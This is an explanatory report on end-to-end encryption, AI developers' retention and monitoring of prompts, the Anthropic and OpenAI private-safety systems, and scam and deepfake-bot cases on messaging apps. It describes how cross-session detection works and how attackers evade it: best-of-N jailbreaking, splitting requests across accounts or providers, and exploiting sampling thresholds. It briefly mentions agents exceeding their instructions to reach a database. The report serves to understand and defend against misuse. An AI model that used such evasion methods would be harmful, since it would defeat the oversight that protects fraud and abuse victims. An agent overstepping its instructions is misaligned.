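# End-to-end encryption and the monitoring of AI misuse

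## What does end-to-end encryption hide, and from whom?

With end-to-end encryption (E2EE), only the communicating devices hold the keys to a message, so the service carrying it cannot read it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), dates its spread to around 2011, when messaging apps such as Signal, Apple's iMessage and WhatsApp began to adopt it by default. Meta's WhatsApp now has about three billion users. Journalists and dissidents depend on E2EE, as do people having everyday conversations. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024), argue that ordinary users protect those in danger, because using a widely used app does not attract suspicion.

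Companies that develop AI models catch misuse largely by reading what users type and what the models answer. Misuse here means using a model to commit fraud, make sexual abuse imagery (above all child sexual abuse material, or CSAM), attack computer systems, or get help with weapons. Reading conversations becomes less effective when they move to where the developer can't see them, or when someone takes a model's answer and uses it elsewhere. Encryption is one of several ways this happens.

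### One message between two phones

Suppose Ana sends Ben a message on WhatsApp. It goes to the company's server before it reaches his phone, and without further protection the company could read everything that passed through. E2EE still sends messages through the server, but encrypts them so that the company can't read them.

When Ben installed the app, his phone generated several pairs of keys. It sent the public keys to the server, which sends them to anyone who wants to write to Ben. The private keys stayed on his phone, and WhatsApp (2017) states in its security whitepaper that its server never has access to them. To open a conversation, Ana's phone fetches Ben's public keys and combines them with its own private keys to compute a secret number. Ben's phone can compute the same number from its private keys and Ana's public keys, but the server can't because it has only the public keys.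 The two phones use this number to derive a separate key for each message, with 32 bytes for encrypting the text, 32 for detecting tampering, and 16 as a starting value for the encryption. Ana's phone encrypts the message, the server forwards the unreadable data, and Ben's phone decrypts it.

Cryptographers require that nobody except the sender and the intended recipients can learn anything from the encrypted text apart from its length. As Knodel and colleagues explain, an outsider must not be able to tell even which letter the message begins with, or whether it contains a given word. A company therefore cannot offer E2EE and also run a keyword filter on its servers, because the filter would have to detect words in the messages.

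The standard covers only content. WhatsApp (2026) states in its privacy policy that it deletes messages from its servers on delivery and keeps undelivered ones, still encrypted, for up to 30 days. But it also records when and how often people use the service, their IP addresses and phone models, and which groups they belong to, and it can read group names, group descriptions and profile pictures. This is metadata, which is data about a communication other than its content. How much metadata exists depends on the company. A grand jury in Washington demanded records from Signal on 37 phone numbers, asking only when each account was created and when it last connected. Signal (2026) had records to hand over for six of the numbers.

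Protection also stops at the endpoints, the devices or programs where a message is readable. Ben can photograph his screen or show the chat to the police. He can report Ana to WhatsApp, which then receives information about both of them. His phone may also copy his messages to a cloud backup, and such backups have mattered in investigations. Just Security's *We Now Know What Information the FBI Can Obtain* describes an internal FBI chart, current as of November 2020, that lists iMessage and WhatsApp among the apps whose stored messages agents could sometimes get. If an iMessage user had turned on Apple's cloud backup, the backup contained both the messages and a copy of the key, and Apple would disclose both under a warrant. Apple and WhatsApp now offer end-to-end encrypted backups, but users have to turn them on.

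All of this assumes that the app does what its maker says. WhatsApp's code is closed, and a class action reported in early 2026 alleges that Meta has been able to read almost every user's messages since 2016. Green's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* (2026) finds no solid evidence in the complaint. Green, who did two weeks of paid work for Facebook in 2016, cannot rule the allegation out, but argues that a leak on that scale would have to run through the app on users' phones, where researchers could find it by taking the app apart. This is a good argument against secret mass reading, but a weaker one against an attack on a few chosen people in which the server hands out false keys. Green notes that government agencies have proposed this kind of attack.

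### Encryption in transit and at rest

Almost every online service encrypts something, so the word "encrypted" alone tells a user little about who can read their data. Encryption in transit protects data between a device and the service's server. Someone monitoring the café Wi-Fi can't read it, but the server can. Encryption at rest protects stored data from a thief who steals the disk, though not from anyone who holds the key. A service can use both and still be able to read everything its users send. An ordinary cloud chatbot has to work this way because the model needs a readable prompt to answer.

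Telegram has more than a billion active users and a reputation for secrecy, but only its calls and "secret chats" have E2EE, as its *FAQ for the Technically Inclined* confirms. Users must deliberately start a secret chat on one particular device. Standard "cloud chats", whether between two people or in a group, are encrypted between each device and Telegram's servers and again in storage, but Telegram controls the keys. It splits them among several jurisdictions so that no single court can compel it to produce messages, and says it has never disclosed any. This legal and organisational barrier depends on Telegram's continued willingness to maintain it. Telegram defends cloud chats on the practical grounds that people who lose their phones keep their messages.

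Signal, iMessage and personal chats on WhatsApp use E2EE by default, and Meta has been extending that default to chats between friends and family on Messenger. On 8 May 2026, Instagram dropped its optional encrypted chats. Meta's reason was that few people had used them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram*. On 12 May, Klosowski (2026) reported in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats* that Apple and Google had begun to encrypt messages between iPhones and Android phones in their standard apps, provided the mobile carrier supports it.

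Green's *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024) observes that many people use Telegram less as a private messenger than as a social network. Its groups hold up to 200,000 members, its channels can broadcast to unlimited audiences, and an owner can admit people through an invitation link. Closed groups, invitation-only channels and chats with bots are semi-private, meaning that outsiders cannot easily see into them but the platform may be able to read them. Whether Telegram reads them is a matter of policy. It takes down illegal public content and provides a button for reporting messages, but in answer to a question about copyright it says that it processes no requests concerning private groups and chats.

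### Where the AI comes in

An AI model cannot use encrypted text, so an endpoint has to give it a readable copy of any private message it works on. Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, point out that pasting a message into a chatbot does not break E2EE, though it may well betray a confidence. One member of a group can expose everyone else's messages by switching on a service that uploads whatever the group writes. An AI assistant in an encrypted chat tends to increase the number of parties who can read it, which is why EFF, the American digital rights group, wants such features to stay out of encrypted conversations unless users opt in.

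People who misuse AI can combine a model and a messaging app in different ways, and each leaves a different trail.

In the simplest case, a fraudster asks an ordinary cloud chatbot for a convincing plea for money and pastes the answer into WhatsApp. The chatbot's developer has the request, and the messaging company carries the result.

The AI can also sit inside the messaging app. On Telegram this is often a bot run by an independent developer, who passes the user's messages to a model and returns its replies to the chat. The bot is an endpoint, so its operator can read what reaches it. Duong notes in *Telegram prohibits collecting data for AI use* that bot developers can gain access to chat histories and conversations in progress. Some assistants belong to the messaging company itself. When WhatsApp users ask Meta AI a question, Meta receives the question, but this does not give it the user's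 other chats.

A third possibility is an AI chat that leaves its provider with little or nothing to inspect. Some developers agree by contract not to store a customer's prompts and answers (zero data retention). Others build the service so that they cannot read the conversation at all, usually by processing it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a server designed to prevent the server's operator from reading what it processes. Green considers Apple's version a much weaker guarantee than encryption, because it depends on complicated hardware and software working as intended, while encryption depends on mathematics.

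Finally, a person can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may copy, and run it at home. No prompt leaves the machine.

The table shows what each party can see. A network observer is someone like an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi router. The police column applies to officers who have the necessary legal papers. According to Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities*, officers in the United States need a court order for records such as IP addresses and a search warrant for stored content.

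| Arrangement | AI developer | Messaging company | Bot's operator | Network observer | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud chatbot, output carried into an encrypted chat | Prompts and answers, but not what the person does with them | Metadata, and any messages a participant reports | No bot involved | Connections to both services and their timing | Prompts and answers the developer still holds; messaging metadata; messages from a phone, a readable backup or a participant |
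| AI bot or assistant in a messaging app | Text that the bot passes to the model, often without the user's identity | On ordinary Telegram, the whole chat; in an E2EE app, metadata and anything addressed to the company's own assistant | Messages to the bot, and group messages if the bot has access | Connection to the messaging app | Whatever the developer, the company and the operator each hold |
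| AI chat unreadable to its provider, or not stored | If unreadable, account and connection data; if not stored, content during the request and normally none afterwards | Nothing, unless it also hosts the AI chat | No bot involved | Connection to the AI service | Account data; past conversations only from the user's device |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Nothing after the download | Metadata, if the user sends the output through an E2EE chat | No bot involved | The download | Files and saved chats on the device, if officers can unlock it |

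Encryption causes only some of these gaps. In the fraud example, the chatbot's developer sees the whole request but loses track of the answer once the fraudster copies it. That would happen even if the messaging app had no encryption, because another company runs the app. E2EE prevents that company from seeing the fraud arrive. With a Telegram bot, there may be no E2EE anywhere. The AI developer has trouble because an operator stands between it and the users, so requests from many strangers can look like one customer's traffic. Zero data retention is a promise about storage, and a home computer running its own model has no provider to keep out. If every messaging company abandoned E2EE, those companies could read the messages in which people pass on AI output, but AI developers would see no more of what happens on a home computer than they do now.

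Even with access to content, detecting misuse at this scale requires software. Hash matching compares a file's hash, a compact fingerprint computed from the file, with a list of hashes of known illegal files. It needs no AI, but it misses images that are not yet on the list, which normally includes any image a model has just generated. A classifier is a model that scores how likely content is to belong to a prohibited category, such as CSAM or fraud. It can flag material that nobody has seen before, but it also raises some false alarms. Both tools need readable content, so they can run only on the user's own device or on a server that can read the content.

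## What do AI developers see and keep?

The developer of an ordinary cloud chatbot can read every prompt. How much misuse it finds depends on the checks it runs while the model answers and on how much text it still has when it reviews conversations later.

### One prompt from start to finish

A fraudster might ask a chatbot to write a message from a stranded relative who needs money. A classifier scores the request and can block it before an answer reaches the user. The model may also refuse, because its developer trained it not to help with fraud. Neither check is likely to stop the request if the fraudster doesn't mention the fraud, since honest people who are stranded write much the same message. Some checks redirect parts of a conversation instead of blocking them. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that sent the sensitive parts, such as signs of acute distress, to a different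 model.

The developer then usually logs the prompt and the answer. When companies connect their own software to OpenAI's models through its API (application programming interface), OpenAI keeps what it calls abuse monitoring logs, which can hold prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as a classifier's scores. Provider-side logging gives the developer another chance to catch the fraudster, because software can search a month of requests and find forty requests for messages from a stranded relative. OpenAI tells European users in its privacy policy that it monitors content on its platforms to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

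If the software flags something, a person may read it. The rules for this vary, and Anthropic has published fairly detailed ones for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter. The developer can then clear the user, or suspend or close the account, and in a few cases it goes to the police.

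Only the first of these stages works without storage. A classifier can score a request without storing it. The score can reflect a fairly long history, because a request to a chat model normally includes the earlier turns of the same conversation. But the classifier cannot use previous conversations or anything the same person typed from another account.

### How long the text stays

Retention periods depend more on the product than on the company. A person using a free chatbot, a bank with an enterprise contract and a programmer running a Telegram bot may all send prompts to the same model under different rules. The table gives the main periods. Its entries for consumer plans are the terms the three companies had published in 2025. The entries for ChatGPT's business plans follow the account OpenAI gave when The New York Times demanded user data in a copyright suit. The two-year limit for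 flagged Claude conversations comes from *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 analysis by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Service | Ordinary retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
| ChatGPT Team, Enterprise and Edu | The user (Team) or the administrator (Enterprise, Edu) decides; deleted chats go within 30 days | Legal requirement |
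| OpenAI API, default | Abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Legal requirement, or a need to protect OpenAI's services or other people |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | No prompts or answers after the request | Images flagged as possible CSAM; features that cannot work without storage |
| Claude, consumer plans | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training on the chats | Flagged conversations, up to two years |
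| Claude's most capable models, business use | At least 30 days | Flagged conversations, up to two years; legal requirement |
| Gemini app | 18 months unless the user changes it; temporary chats for 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to three years |

Developers keep temporary chats after they disappear from the user's screen, partly to look for abuse. The chats are stored for up to a month at OpenAI and three days at Google. If a classifier flags a conversation, it can be kept for two years instead of 30 days. Classifiers make mistakes, so the people whose conversations are kept longest include some who did nothing wrong.

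Zero data retention (ZDR) is the main alternative to logging, but it is less common than sales material suggests. OpenAI grants it only to approved API customers, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* confirms that people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans cannot have it. ZDR also has exceptions. Customers with ZDR still leave data with OpenAI when they use its file storage or fine-tuning. OpenAI scans uploaded images for CSAM and keeps suspect ones for a person to check, regardless of the contract. ZDR excludes "customer content" from retention, but OpenAI lists classifier scores separately, as metadata derived from that content.

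In return for the privacy, OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. This is reasonable for a hospital whose users are its doctors, but would be less so for someone running a bot open to anyone on Telegram. Such an operator would ordinarily be on the default API terms, under which OpenAI keeps the bot's traffic for up to 30 days but can tell the bot's users apart only if the operator attaches an identifier to each.

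### Studying conversations in bulk

Logs are also too large for people to read. Anthropic built Clio, a system its researchers described in December 2024, to learn what people were doing with Claude without having staff open individual chats. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of, for example, the task the user wanted done, under instructions to leave out identifying details. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups those that are close together. A model then gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining summaries for private information. Analysts can explore the resulting map of topics from general to specific.

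The researchers tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the distribution of topics with about 94% accuracy. Clio also helped with safety work, in one case revealing a network of accounts that used similarly built prompts to produce spam for search engines. The individual conversations did not necessarily break any rule, so a classifier judging each one alone was unlikely to flag them. Anthropic also compared Clio's results with those of its classifiers to find harmless topics that the classifiers kept flagging and harmful ones that they missed.

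Clio reduces what people see, but a model still reads every conversation in the sample, so Anthropic needs access to the text. The company excluded customers with ZDR agreements from the analysis. The minimum group size protects a user with an unusual medical problem by leaving them out of the results, but it also leaves out a lone user with an unusual plan for a cyberattack. Bulk analysis is good at finding campaigns, but to find one person misusing the model alone, a developer needs to connect that user's requests over time.

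### Why one request is rarely enough

Cross-session detection means finding misuse by linking many requests, over time or across accounts. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question alone could come from the company's own security team, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

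A calculation with invented numbers shows how much memory can matter. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning an attack. Suppose too that the account sends requests of a kind that attackers send 1.5 times as often as honest users do. By Bayes' rule, each such request multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.5, so after *n* requests the odds are

(1 / 99,999) × 1.5ⁿ.

One request raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 100,000, which is too low to be useful. The probability rises to about 1 in 1,700 after ten linked requests, 3% after 20, and 66% after 30. A system that deletes each request after scoring it can't get beyond 1.5 in 100,000, however good its classifier is, because any single request is such weak evidence.

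Even if 66% of flags were correct, a third of the flagged accounts would be innocent, and if only 3% were correct, nearly all of them would be. Somebody has to review the flags before closing accounts, so the choice of reviewer matters.

The arithmetic also assumes that requests are independent once we know whether the user is honest, and real requests rarely are. A student on a security course asks about software weaknesses in the first week and remote access in the second because the syllabus covers them in that order. After the first question, the later ones add little evidence, so each should multiply the odds by a number much closer to 1. If 30 requests contain only as much independent evidence as ten, the probability falls from 66% to about 0.06%, so a detector that assumed independence would wrongly flag many students.

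Correlation can sometimes count against the user instead. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a blocked prompt, hoping one will get through. The hundredth variation adds almost no evidence as a separate request, but few honest users send a hundred, so the repetition is strong evidence of misuse.

In the simple version of the calculation, a developer could delete every prompt and store only a running number for each account. When the requests are correlated, that number can't distinguish a syllabus from a plan, so a person or a program has to review the text, or at least a detailed summary of it. This is a reason to keep content for a while, but it doesn't settle who should keep it.

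Attackers can also exploit the limits of what the system remembers by splitting up their requests. If an attacker divides thirty requests equally among three accounts, the developer sees three accounts at 1 in 1,700 unless it can link them. Dividing the requests among three developers has the same effect, and no retention policy at any one developer would help.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models, and it now keeps prompts and answers from them for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies that name to models that cross certain capability thresholds and would do more harm if misused. The first were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly around cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic has since added versions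 5.1 and 5.2 of both. The rule affected businesses that had negotiated to have nothing stored, but not users of its consumer plans, whose chats it was already storing.

Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. It later added the use of stolen credentials. If a criminal uses a company's stolen login, each request comes from a legitimate account, so the theft may show only as a change in the account's normal behaviour.

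The rule also applied to customers who bought Claude through a cloud company. To use Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, they had to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explained at the launch that this setting allowed Bedrock to retain their data and share it with model developers, and that Anthropic required human review as well as 30 days' storage. InfoQ (2026) reported that three days later Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. Customers who had turned on data sharing for a whole account to use the models lost access to them, but the setting stayed on. Fable 5 has since become generally available again.

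Many businesses and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to use it. The foundation runs a well-known test of AI reasoning and did not want to expose its private questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic admitted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

The customers objected partly because banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see certain material, including privileged legal documents, confidential financial information and reports on drug safety. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that letting another company hold such data can require notifying every client and rewriting contracts. Stored text can also leak, and courts can demand it. In The New York Times case, a court ordered OpenAI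 to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased. A promise to keep stored text safe would not have protected customers from that order, but OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never held their data.

OpenAI took advantage of the discontent on 19 August, when it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering ZDR with its best models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* mentions that The Wall Street Journal saw this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic's main premise, saying that its own ZDR safeguards judged each interaction separately and that this was no longer enough. The two companies disagreed over whether the developer's staff had to be able to read the stored text. Within two weeks,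 Anthropic had moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

### Letting the customer keep the log

Under both OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer stores the conversations and the developer's software scans them for patterns, but the developer's employees do not see them.

OpenAI's version stores only part of the traffic. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by Convective, a consultancy that has worked through OpenAI's implementation guide, describes the process. When a classifier refers an interaction or a sampling rule selects it, PSP encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage with a 30-day expiry. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location, but no copy. Automated review of related records can then produce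 an alert. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account.

Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of the customer's traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a detection produces a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into its existing monitoring tools. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team looks these up in its own records. The software also checks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

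| | Private Safety Processing (with ZDR) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer, for 30 days | The customer, if it chooses to; Anthropic's standard period is 30 days |
| What goes into storage | Interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Prompts and answers over a rolling window |
| Who holds the keys | With customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record | The customer, if it chooses to |
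| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems; on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company's |
| What the developer learns | Category and severity of an alert | Not stated in the announcement |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |

The difference in what each system stores could matter a good deal. In the invented example, every request was only slightly suspicious, so if PSP's classifier refers only clearly suspicious requests, most of the attacker's 30 will be stored only if they are sampled. At a sampling rate of one in ten, about three would remain, and three requests at 1.5 to 1 bring the probability to roughly 3 in 100,000. A classifier that refers even faint signals would avoid this problem, but the system would then store far more innocent text. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the threshold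 nor the sampling rate. Anthropic's approach keeps the weak evidence, but leaves the customer with a complete record that a thief or a court might want.

Even when the customer controls the keys, the developer's software has to decrypt the conversations to analyse them, wherever they are. Anthropic explains that with customer-managed keys, which it also offers for other stored data, its systems use the customer's key, and the customer's cloud provider records every use. The customer can check that record and withdraw the key. This is useful protection against a curious employee or a stolen disk, but it is not end-to-end encryption.

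*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* made this criticism before either system launched. It said that "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it" are different claims, and that neither company had explained how its software would read data that the company said it could not see. Neither had published an independent audit or its criteria for calling activity unsafe. One possible answer is to run the analysis inside trusted execution environments and use remote attestation, in which the hardware provides cryptographic proof of the software it is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes these techniques for safety checks and lists the difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because attestation proves only which program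 is running, so somebody must still decide whether the new program is as trustworthy as the old one.

Both systems are now being rolled out. OpenAI said in August that it would publish a technical white paper in September, and its API documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. OpenAI began introducing PSP in phases on 22 September and lists it among the retention options for API customers. Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) dates the change for enterprise customers to 23 November. EFS works with Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come.

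Anthropic has let eligible organisations use the Fable models with ZDR for their internal applications until they can move to EFS, so for now these customers have neither retention nor the new monitoring. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as the end of this arrangement on Bedrock. After that, Amazon will hold all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, but will not share the text with the models' developers. Anthropic called retention essential for these models, yet has gone without it for selected customers for several months. It evidently judged that large, identifiable businesses were a tolerable risk for that long. That judgement is sensible, but it depends on knowing who the customers are, not on monitoring their use of the models.

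### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Both systems send the detailed alert to the customer. This works well if the customer is the victim. A bank whose login has been stolen wants to know, and its own staff can tell faster than Anthropic's whether an unusual burst of requests came from a thief or a new project. The same applies if one employee misuses the model or an agent goes beyond its instructions. Most cases in the two announcements are of this kind.

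If a criminal group instead sets up a software company, gets approval for one of these arrangements and uses the model to plan break-ins, the alert goes to the group itself. The group then learns that it has been noticed, and perhaps which requests triggered the alert.

Under PSP, OpenAI also learns the category and severity. It can suspend the company without the company's agreement, so the group can't prevent action by ignoring the alert. But OpenAI would be acting on a label, without having read the conversations. If the group appeals and says it was testing a client's defences, the group chooses which conversations to show. It also controls the storage and might delete the worst of them. OpenAI should be able to tell from its index that a record is missing, but it can't recover what the record contained.

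OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a particular customer on particular models where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under this arrangement, called Safety Retention, it may store conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them. A milder version, Private Retention, stores encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure and rules out human review unless the law requires it. In both cases OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. ZDR would mean little to honest customers without that promise, but the notice also gives criminal customers a chance to leave. Safety Retention is therefore better at stopping further misuse on OpenAI's service than at uncovering past misuse.

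Anthropic's position is harder to assess. It says that flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there", and that its own employees do not have to review them. Its announcement does not state whether Anthropic receives even the category of an alert. If Anthropic receives nothing, cross-session detection gives no protection against a customer who is itself the attacker, because only that customer is warned.

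Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic under the temporary ZDR arrangement, and may withdraw that arrangement in response to misuse. If the same holds under EFS, the criminal company would still have individual requests blocked and could still lose its account. Anthropic considered these checks insufficient when it introduced the 30-day rule.

Much therefore depends on which customers the companies accept. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, and neither company lets people sign up for its system with just an email address and a credit card. A sham business would have to get through a sales process that a fraudster on a consumer plan never faces. Screening works less well for the customers' own clients. Anthropic is working to support outside products that serve eligible customers, and certain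 products built on Claude may already extend ZDR to their own business clients. An alert may then go to a reseller, which has done nothing wrong but may be reluctant to investigate a client who pays well.

An attacker could also spread the work over several customers' accounts, perhaps with logins stolen from each. Anthropic justified its 30-day rule partly by the need to compare activity across accounts. When every customer keeps its own log, that comparison requires software that can read all the logs, or at least a shared record of the alerts. Anthropic's announcement does not say whether EFS can connect activity at two different customers. If it cannot, each security team would investigate its own ten requests, at odds of about 1 in 1,700.

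## What AI misuse has been found in private messaging?

Thousands of people can use an AI model through one account with its developer. In its August threat report, Anthropic (2025) described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users, which its operator marketed as an aid to romance scams. In these scams, a criminal courts someone online and then asks for money. The bot let users choose between AI models. It advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies and offered other companies' models for improving profile pictures. It supported scams against people in the United States, Japan and Korea, although its own messages were mostly in Chinese.

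E2EE did not hide this bot's activity, because Telegram and the operator could read its chats and Anthropic received whatever the bot passed to Claude. Yet Anthropic learned of the scheme from an independent researcher. This may be because some of the requests looked innocent. In one example Anthropic published, a user asked the bot to compliment a potential victim, and a shy person with honest intentions might ask for the same thing. The bot's marketing on Telegram made its purpose plain, but the prompts did not include that marketing. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 users were scammers or how many people they defrauded.

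A year later Anthropic reported a much larger operation, which it called a "cousin" of the bot. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude posing as a person. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep talking. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 per person. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the charges or the deception. There were clearer signs outside the conversations, such as developer documents describing a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app.

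### The Cambodian scam centre, step by step

Scam centres are workplaces where organised criminals defraud people online. Many are in Southeast Asia and staffed by forced labour. According to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025), WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI disrupted scams run from one such centre in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) had described the operation earlier, in June, from the first prompt to the payment.

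The scammers offered easy work, such as liking TikTok videos for more than $5 each. Some sellers charge under $10 for a thousand likes, so the offer was over 500 times that rate. The target did a few tasks, saw their supposed earnings grow, and then had to pay a deposit or fee to continue.

The operators used ChatGPT to write short job offers. They texted one to what looked like a random set of British mobile numbers, including that of an OpenAI investigator. People who responded continued on WhatsApp, where they received routine introductory messages that ChatGPT had apparently not written. The operators then passed these people to a "mentor" on Telegram, who assigned the tasks. In one Telegram message, they told a target to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and send it to an unnamed merchant.

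The network used ChatGPT mostly to translate. Its operators worked in Chinese, while their targets wrote in English, Spanish, Swahili, German and other languages. An operator pasted in a target's message for a Chinese translation, then pasted in a Chinese reply to have it translated into the target's language.

| Step | Who could read it | What others could see |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the job offer | OpenAI | Nothing |
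| Text message to strangers | The recipients and their mobile networks | OpenAI had the draft, but normally no list of recipients |
| Introductory messages on WhatsApp | The scammer and the target | WhatsApp had metadata; OpenAI had nothing |
| Chat with the Telegram "mentor" | The scammer, the target and, unless it was a secret chat, Telegram | OpenAI had whatever the operators translated |
| Translating the conversation | OpenAI, which received both sides | The messaging company saw the messages only if it could read the chat |
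| Liking videos | TikTok, which saw the likes | TikTok had no sign of why the person was liking them |
| Paying in cryptocurrency | The scammer and the target | The seller saw an ordinary purchase; OpenAI saw any demand for money it had written or translated |

Meta argues that scammers move people between services to limit what each company can see. Removing E2EE from WhatsApp would have filled one gap in the table, but WhatsApp still would not have seen the prompt, the later chat on Telegram or the payment.

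When the operators translated messages from other companies' apps, OpenAI received the text, including WhatsApp messages that WhatsApp itself could not read. OpenAI got these messages only because the operators did not speak their targets' languages and chose a cloud model to translate. This also reduced the targets' privacy, because their words went to OpenAI without their knowledge.

OpenAI still could not tell how many people the network had reached, citing "limited visibility". It knew that some had paid, from reports elsewhere and from translated conversations in which "employees" were demanding refunds. Meta announced that it had banned 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, but that figure is not limited to accounts that used AI or were involved in this case.

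### Other scam networks

OpenAI found a similar pattern in other networks. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that translated and wrote short comments for a romance and investment scam. Meta had recently identified related activity on its own platform. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), published that October, describes another network that sent bulk text messages, this time to American numbers, and again the messages reached an OpenAI investigator. The texts invited people to WhatsApp groups with names resembling that of a real investment firm. A newcomer would find about half a dozen members discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors, some more confident than others. The scammers had scripted the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

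OpenAI had the scammers' script, and its investigator had the messages from their WhatsApp groups. WhatsApp could not read those messages but still banned the groups. The scammers then used ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them.

In another case, the first lead came from WhatsApp in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) traces a network to the area around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. Its members posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. Their communications suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not confirm the losses. The network's accounts also held records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations about apparent detention and attempted escapes. A company that reads such accounts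 to protect fraud victims may therefore also find evidence that some of the scammers are being held captive.

Another Cambodian network ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. It used both an automated chatbot and people prompting ChatGPT by hand, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters, in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, that OpenAI believed the network had probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month.

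These cases do not show how much AI adds to fraud. OpenAI found that most of the scammers added its models to methods they already used, largely to translate and to write more messages. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them, though a developer can make that comparison only for its own product.

### Bots that make sexual images of real people

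Image-abuse bots turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image, without meaningfully checking whether the person consented. Jarvis studied these bots over two weeks in June 2026 for the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research organisation, and reported the findings in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*. The study used information that the bots and related channels displayed publicly, and did not involve uploading anyone's picture. One bot displayed almost 60,000 monthly users. In 2024, WIRED found at least 50 such bots, whose displayed user totals added up to more than four million. Anyone who used several bots would be counted several times, and the totals do not measure how many images the bots made or how many people were in them.

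Many of these bots were easy to find because their operators promoted them in public posts. The operators took payment inside Telegram and rewarded users for bringing in others. Some also published users' images in galleries, where strangers could see people whose photographs users had uploaded.

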